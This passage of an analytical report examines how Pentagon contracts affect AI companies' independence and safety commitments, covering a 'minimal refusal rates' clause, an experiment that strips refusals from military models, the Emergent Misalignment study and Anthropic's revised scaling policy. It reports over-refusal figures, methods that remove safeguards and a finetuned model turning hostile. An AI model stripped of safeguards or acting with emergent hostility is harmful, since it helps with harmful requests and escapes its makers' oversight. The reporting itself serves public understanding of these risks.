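Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that a government might nationalise it. Companies list remote dangers in prospectuses to protect themselves from lawsuits, and this one also mentions human extinction, so the warning isn't a forecast.

A US president probably can't nationalise an AI company without Congress. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled six to three that he had no authority to do so. The Defense Production Act originally allowed the president to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953.

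Congress could pass a new law allowing the government to take over an AI company. President Wilson took over the railways in 1917 under a law passed the year before, and the government ran them until 1920. The Constitution would require the government to pay the AI company's owners a fair price, which for Anthropic could be close to a trillion dollars. The government would then own the models and data centres, but it would still have to persuade the researchers to stay.

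The other powers in the table cost much less than nationalisation, which would require the government to pay shareholders and run the company. An official who can delay a licence or exclude a supplier may get most of what nationalisation would provide. Nationalisation would become more likely if officials came to see one company's model as a weapon too dangerous for a private company to control.

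### What protects a company's independence

Lin's March order protected Anthropic by blocking the wider ban, which could have cut off the company's access to computing power. But while a court can undo an illegal punishment, it can't make an agency buy Claude or restore the trust of a customer who left in the meantime.

Revenue from civilian customers protects a company when the government threatens to stop buying from it. That revenue offers less protection when the government threatens to withhold a license, because a large civilian business gives officials more to interrupt. Anthropic could do without the Pentagon's $200 million agreement, but it could not do without permission to serve its customers.

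Ownership determines who inside the company can refuse a government demand. In October 2026 Fortune described the voting structure in Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public. A trust, whose members may not directly hold the company's stock, elects most of the board. Through a company they own, the seven founders hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on almost everything else. Public investors alarmed by a government threat therefore can't easily replace the people who refused to give in.

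This protection has limits. The company can amend the trust's powers, and the founders lose their special vote if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. Founders can also use their control to agree with the government. Larry Page and Sergey Brin held a majority of the votes at Google's parent company when Google dropped its ban on AI weapons. Export controls also apply to a company whatever its share structure.

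Government agencies' need for a model may protect the company that makes it more than the company's charter does. Within weeks of the supply chain designation, Anthropic was briefing officials on Mythos, a model that is especially good at cybersecurity. According to Lin's order, senior White House officials met Amodei in April to discuss working together on it. News reports indicated that the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA had begun to use it. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so it was adopting an Anthropic model while another part of the department was removing the company's products. Parts of the NSA later lost access to Mythos, which affected the government's own staff.

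An agency's need for a company's model can fade quickly, as it did when the Pentagon replaced Claude. It can also tempt officials to force the company to supply the model, because the case for such an order gets stronger as the need grows. A company would be best protected if agencies valued its model but could manage without it for a while, so that a dispute would hurt both sides.

### Does avoiding defence work help?

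If Calder had never sold anything to the Navy, the Pentagon couldn't threaten to cancel its contracts, or demand looser terms at renewal after Calder had spent heavily on security clearances and special models. Officials would also find it harder to compel Calder to supply a version for classified work, because it wouldn't already have one.

Calder would still need export licences and have to follow any rules Congress passed. Its contractor customers might still lose access to its model for military work, since the 2018 act can apply to suppliers without their own Pentagon contract. With no generals using its model, Calder would also have fewer allies in the government to object if an official took it offline.

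Constantin notes that the European Union's AI Act doesn't cover systems used only for military or national security purposes. A European developer that refuses such work therefore has to rely on its contract. It has no American-style designation to challenge in court and may face less risk of formal punishment, but its government can still favour a more cooperative rival.

Avoiding defence work makes a company less dependent on one customer, but it gives little protection from the state. A company that wants to keep its limits on how its AI is used may gain more from clear legal restrictions on what officials can do to it, which would also help companies that supply the military.

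## What military work does to safety commitments

On February 24, 2026, the day Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum, the company dropped a promise to stop training more powerful models if it couldn't make them safe. Two days later it refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Since a company can evidently keep one safety commitment while abandoning another, it helps to examine each separately.

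| Commitment | How military work could weaken it | How military work could strengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on use | The customer wants a limit removed and can buy elsewhere | A signed contract binds the customer more firmly than a web page |
| Model refusals | The customer wants a version that refuses less | Users' complaints reveal pointless refusals that the company can fix |
| Testing before release | The Pentagon wants new models within 30 days | Officials test the model on problems and data that the company lacks |
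| Public disclosure | Secrecy rules cover what the model does and how it fails | Hardly at all |
| Outside evaluation | Testers without clearances can't reach the classified version | Government testers can |
| Conditions for pausing | Officials see a pause as a gift to a rival country | Intelligence agencies can help protect models from theft |

### What the contract papers contain

The Pentagon's 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI cover much more than access to software. The Intercept sued for the contract papers and published its account of them in September 2026. Besides the briefings, risk forecasts and simulated crises, all four companies agreed to comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy. Google also agreed to brief officials on how America's adversaries use AI, and to run seminars on using AI responsibly. In return, the Pentagon may share test datasets and other sensitive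 information.

The test datasets may matter most for safety, because companies tend to improve whatever they measure. A dataset that rewards a model for answering every military question counts refusals as mistakes, but training on one that penalises a model for confusing an ambulance with a troop carrier could save lives. The published descriptions don't show which kind the companies received.

The agreements also list refining models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and "autonomous systems" as an aim. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in war, told The Intercept that this casts doubt on the companies' supposed limits. The phrase "autonomous systems" is weak evidence for her claim, because it could refer to a supply truck and because Anthropic never objected to all autonomous weapons.

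In the risk forecasts, the companies predict what could go wrong with their next models so that the Pentagon can avoid "strategic surprise". Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, sees a conflict of interest in companies assessing the risks of their own products. She is right that such forecasts can't replace independent tests, but even a buyer with its own testers would want to know what the maker is worried about.

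The government withheld many of the details that would show how the work affects safety. The documents for Google and xAI contain nothing like the blacked-out "System Oversight" section in OpenAI's agreement. This doesn't show that they have less oversight, because The Intercept had not yet received their classified-network agreements.

### The "minimal refusal rates" clause

A released document suggests that the Pentagon wanted a model that would rarely refuse requests. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* describes the document, a version of OpenAI's contract numbered P00003, under which the company would test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models". The document defines these as models "designed for national security use cases" that "have minimal refusal rates".

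OpenAI says it rejected this wording when the Pentagon proposed it. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the papers it received were marked as drafts. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then told The Intercept hours later to disregard that. Days later, the lawyer said it was not the final version and that the correct one would follow, but gave no date. On February 6, OpenAI and the government both signed a paper accepting some version of P00003, but that doesn't establish which text they accepted.

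The Pentagon later said that the phrase "minimal refusal rates" does not appear in any active contract with OpenAI. Different wording could have the same effect, though. OpenAI's February 27 agreement has a section with the same heading about Mission Models, and the government blacked out everything below it.

OpenAI itself says the Pentagon asked for such a model, which is good evidence that it did. There is no good evidence that OpenAI agreed to supply one. The company has said publicly that it does not give the Pentagon "guardrails off" models and is unwilling to remove key safeguards to improve performance on national security work. The request also fits Hegseth's public statements. In a January speech at SpaceX, he promised that the department's AI "will not be woke" and "will work for us" (Fortune, 2026).

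Khlaaf thinks minimal refusal probably means few or no safeguards. It could also mean something closer to Claude Gov, which refuses less when handling classified documents. A refusal rate doesn't show which. Suppose analysts send Calder's model 10,000 requests in a week and it refuses 400. Of those, 390 involve ordinary reports that it refuses to process because they mention a bomb, and ten are requests to track Americans who went to a protest. Calder could cut its refusal rate from 4% to 0.1% by fixing only the mistakes, but a contract that calls for the lowest possible rate gives Calder a reason to remove the last ten refusals as well.

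### Experiments on military models

The most detailed public experiment on this comes from EdgeRunner AI, a company that builds models for the armed forces and wants to eliminate refusals. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 public models and three military ones. US Army veterans, including one with 20 years in the Special Forces, wrote 221 realistic questions that a model might treat as unsafe. Software flagged replies containing phrases such as "I can't", and a second AI model classified each flagged reply as a refusal, an evasion or an honest admission of ignorance. The choice of classifier made little difference, since the three models tried in that role agreed at least 98.6% of the time.

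Companies' models differ greatly in how often they answer the same military questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 answered 4% of them, Claude Opus 4.5 answered 39%, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 answered 67%. The veterans chose questions that were likely to provoke refusals, so these figures don't mean that GPT-5.2 would refuse nearly everything a soldier asked.

The researchers then altered one of their own models to refuse less. They had built it on a small, freely available OpenAI model. The table compares three versions. Changes in accuracy are relative to the original, so a 10% fall would take a score of 80 to 72.

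| Version | Veterans' questions answered | Change in accuracy on military tasks | Change on a test of common misconceptions | Harmful non-military requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost unaltered | 3.3% | −0.3% | +1.0% | 95% |
| Altered | 69.5% | −2.0% | −13.0% | 57% |
| Altered further | 93.1% | −14.3% | −17.3% | 10% |

Removing most of the refusals reduced average accuracy on military tasks only slightly, but removing nearly all of them made the model much worse at those tasks. In the most compliant version shown here, accuracy fell by 28% on personnel questions but only 4% on cyber questions. The researchers found no major pattern in the new mistakes, just more frequent errors in reasoning, which would make them hard for a soldier to anticipate.

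The last column matters most for other safety commitments. FitzGerald and colleagues say that a military model should lose only the refusals that hinder a mission and keep many of its other safeguards, such as those against harassment and impersonation. But their alteration weakened refusals in general. A customer who got more answers about explosives would also get a model more willing to help with other harmful requests.

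For now, the loss of accuracy gives the Pentagon its own reason to leave some refusals in place, but that may change. The researchers recommend training military models without the examples that teach them to refuse military questions. They expect this to avoid the loss but haven't yet shown that it does. They also sell military models and keep most of their test questions private, and a small model may react differently from Claude or ChatGPT.

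Retraining a model for one narrow task can change its behaviour on others. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about a fifth of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. The effect disappeared when the training examples included a legitimate reason for the insecure code, such as a class on computer security. This is mildly reassuring about military retraining, where the user's purpose is usually open and legal. But a model retrained for targeting should still be tested again, because its other behaviour may have changed.

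### What a classified network hides

Outside testers can't easily check the military version of a model. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, can test the public version. The EdgeRunner results show that this might reveal little about a military version, since two versions of one model answered 3% and 93% of the same questions. A tester would need a security clearance to examine the classified version, and probably couldn't publish the findings.

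Secrecy also stops a company from learning from failures. The Intercept reports that Bloomberg asked Amodei whether the American military had used Anthropic's tools in an airstrike that killed 120 schoolchildren on the first day of the Iran war, and that he didn't know. If Claude had misread a map, Anthropic would have had no way to find the error and fix it for other users.

Some checks remain. OpenAI's safety software includes classifiers, programs that screen requests and answers. Its engineers may work at combatant commands, the headquarters that run American military operations, and it says cleared safety researchers will be "in the loop". These engineers and researchers could notice a misuse that no outsider would see, but they would have to raise it inside the company or the government, because telling a journalist could be a crime. OpenAI says it could end the contract if the government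 broke the terms.

The Pentagon has its own testing rules. OpenAI's contract requires autonomous and semi-autonomous systems to be tested in realistic conditions, citing Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapons. The directive also requires that weapons let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". These rules should catch some dangerous systems before they reach a battlefield. But because a chatbot isn't a weapon, the directive may not cover an analyst who asks one to rank fifty buildings and sends the list to a pilot.

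That gap affects limits on use as well as testing. In Scientific American, Peter Asaro, who campaigns for human control of weapons, discussed the American operation against Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. He said that if AI helps to identify targets and people decide which ones to bomb, there is human supervision of the kind campaigners want. But that doesn't settle how carefully people check the AI's choices, and they may come to rely on them. A company can keep its ban on autonomous weapons even when its model selects most of the targets.

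Warren complained in July 2026 that the Pentagon had given neither Congress nor the public meaningful details of its testing and safeguards. She asked how the Pentagon decides what level of human judgment is "appropriate" and how it checks targeting information that comes from AI.

Companies add to the secrecy. After OpenAI signed its agreement, one of its officials, Katrina Mulligan, promised a clearer and more comprehensive explanation of the terms. According to The Intercept, she later told a member of the public, "I do not agree that I'm obligated to share contract language with you."

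### Anthropic's revised scaling policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its voluntary plan for preventing catastrophes such as an AI-assisted biological attack. The first version, from September 2023, tied each level of capability to a set of safeguards. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that this first version included a commitment to pause if the company couldn't keep the risk acceptable. The version of February 24, 2026 replaced that commitment with regular risk reports, goals that Anthropic grades publicly, and a separate list of what it thinks the whole industry should do.

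Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. Its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous, because tests could no longer show that a model was safe, but couldn't show that it was dangerous either. Washington had turned against regulation. And one company probably couldn't meet the strictest requirements alone, such as protecting its models from the best government hackers. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

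Anthropic revised its safety pledge around the time of its talks with the Pentagon, which looked bad. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* discussed the two together and called the combination arguably "chilling". In *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*, Duffy and Eadicicco cite an anonymous source who said the revision was unrelated to the talks, but a source who knows a company's plans may want to protect it.

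The history of the revision is better evidence. The Anthropic employee who led the work writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that they pushed for the change for about a year, so the effort began months before Anthropic signed its Pentagon agreement and even longer before officials first demanded "all lawful uses". According to Slashdot, METR's policy director had also reviewed an early draft. The change also gave Hegseth nothing he had asked for, because he wanted to use Claude without Anthropic's two limits, and a promise about when to stop training did not affect those limits.

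There may still be an indirect link, because the government that threatened Anthropic also helped create the political climate that the company blamed for the revision. The dispute could also have affected the date of the announcement, although there is no evidence of that. On the public record, rivalry explains the change much better than military pressure.

The employee's account also describes a less obvious problem with the old promise. If Anthropic had found that a model crossed one of the higher thresholds, it might have had to pause at great cost, which created "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the model hadn't crossed it. The employee doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls, but a promise that penalizes a company so heavily for an honest finding could corrupt the measurement. That is a decent argument for changing the policy. It is also the argument one would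 expect from a company that had found its promise inconvenient, and the theory that companies drop promises that no longer benefit them also predicts the change.

Anthropic has kept a limited commitment to pause. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, commits the company to delaying development if it has or will soon have a model that can automate AI research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The delay lasts until Anthropic makes a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead. Military work could make this commitment harder to honour, since officials who count on an American lead would be unlikely to welcome a company's decision to give up part of it for safety.

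Secrecy most directly threatens the newer promises to disclose risks. Anthropic's risk reports must cover its "publicly deployed" models and the riskiest models it uses internally. A model that only intelligence agencies use is arguably in neither group, though Anthropic may include it voluntarily. The company may also redact parts of a report to comply with national security restrictions, as long as it discloses each redaction. Outside review is required only if the report covers a model able to automate AI research and the redactions are significant, or if the trust that elects most of Anthropic's board requests a review. Even then, the reviewers won't see anything the law forbids Anthropic to share.

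Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for misaligned AI systems (ones that pursue goals their makers didn't intend) in settings where people rely on them heavily. Anthropic expects that this danger may eventually apply to AI inside governments, where the company's reports could be least informative.

Working with the government could strengthen the policy's security commitments. Anthropic cites a RAND report which found that protection against the most capable state hackers is not yet possible and will probably require help from the national security community. An AI company that has good relations with the NSA is more likely to get that help.

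### Do careful companies improve military practice?

Some people accept these risks because they think a careful supplier makes the military more careful. Microsoft's president made a version of this argument in 2018. The argument should be tested against what companies have achieved.

The best example of a company using a military contract to gain a safeguard is OpenAI, which got the Pentagon to add a ban on deliberate tracking of Americans days after signing, Axios reported. But Anthropic's refusal and public criticism may deserve some of the credit. The Pentagon also said it had no interest in mass domestic surveillance, so it may have given up little by agreeing to the ban.

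OpenAI's request that the Pentagon try to resolve its dispute with Anthropic was less successful, since the formal designation followed within a week. OpenAI also expected to join a working group of AI companies, cloud providers and officials on new capabilities and privacy. That could be useful, but taking part would be evidence of influence only if a rule or a test changed.

Anthropic's experience supports both sides. It exercised some influence by keeping its two limits in force while it supplied the military, but only until officials objected.

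There seems to be no public case of the Pentagon abandoning a planned use of AI, or adding a safety test, because a frontier company advised it to. Secrecy could be hiding some successes, since engineers can't disclose the advice they give in classified briefings. But companies that cite this kind of influence to justify their contracts are asking the public to take the benefits on trust. They could make a better case by getting permission to publish even a few examples, with the operational details removed.

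### Which commitments look fragile

Among safety commitments, refusals in military versions of a model look the most fragile. The customer wants fewer refusals, the company can remove them without changing its public model, and outsiders can't measure the result. Commitments to disclose information about those versions are nearly as fragile, because the law may prevent a company from disclosing it even if it wants to.

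Limits on use are more likely to hold if they are narrow, popular and written into a signed contract. Even then, they depend on someone inside who notices a breach and is willing to object.

Testing before release should hold up better, since military officers who depend on a model have good reasons to want one that works. Tests for accuracy, reliability and sabotage are the most likely to survive. Tests of whether a model would refuse to help with illegal surveillance have less support in the Pentagon. Outside evaluation of public models also looks fairly likely to continue, and nothing in the released contracts appears to prevent it.

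The promise to pause was fragile before the military became involved. Anthropic weakened its promise because it feared falling behind competitors, and it would have faced the same competition even if it had never sold anything to the Pentagon.
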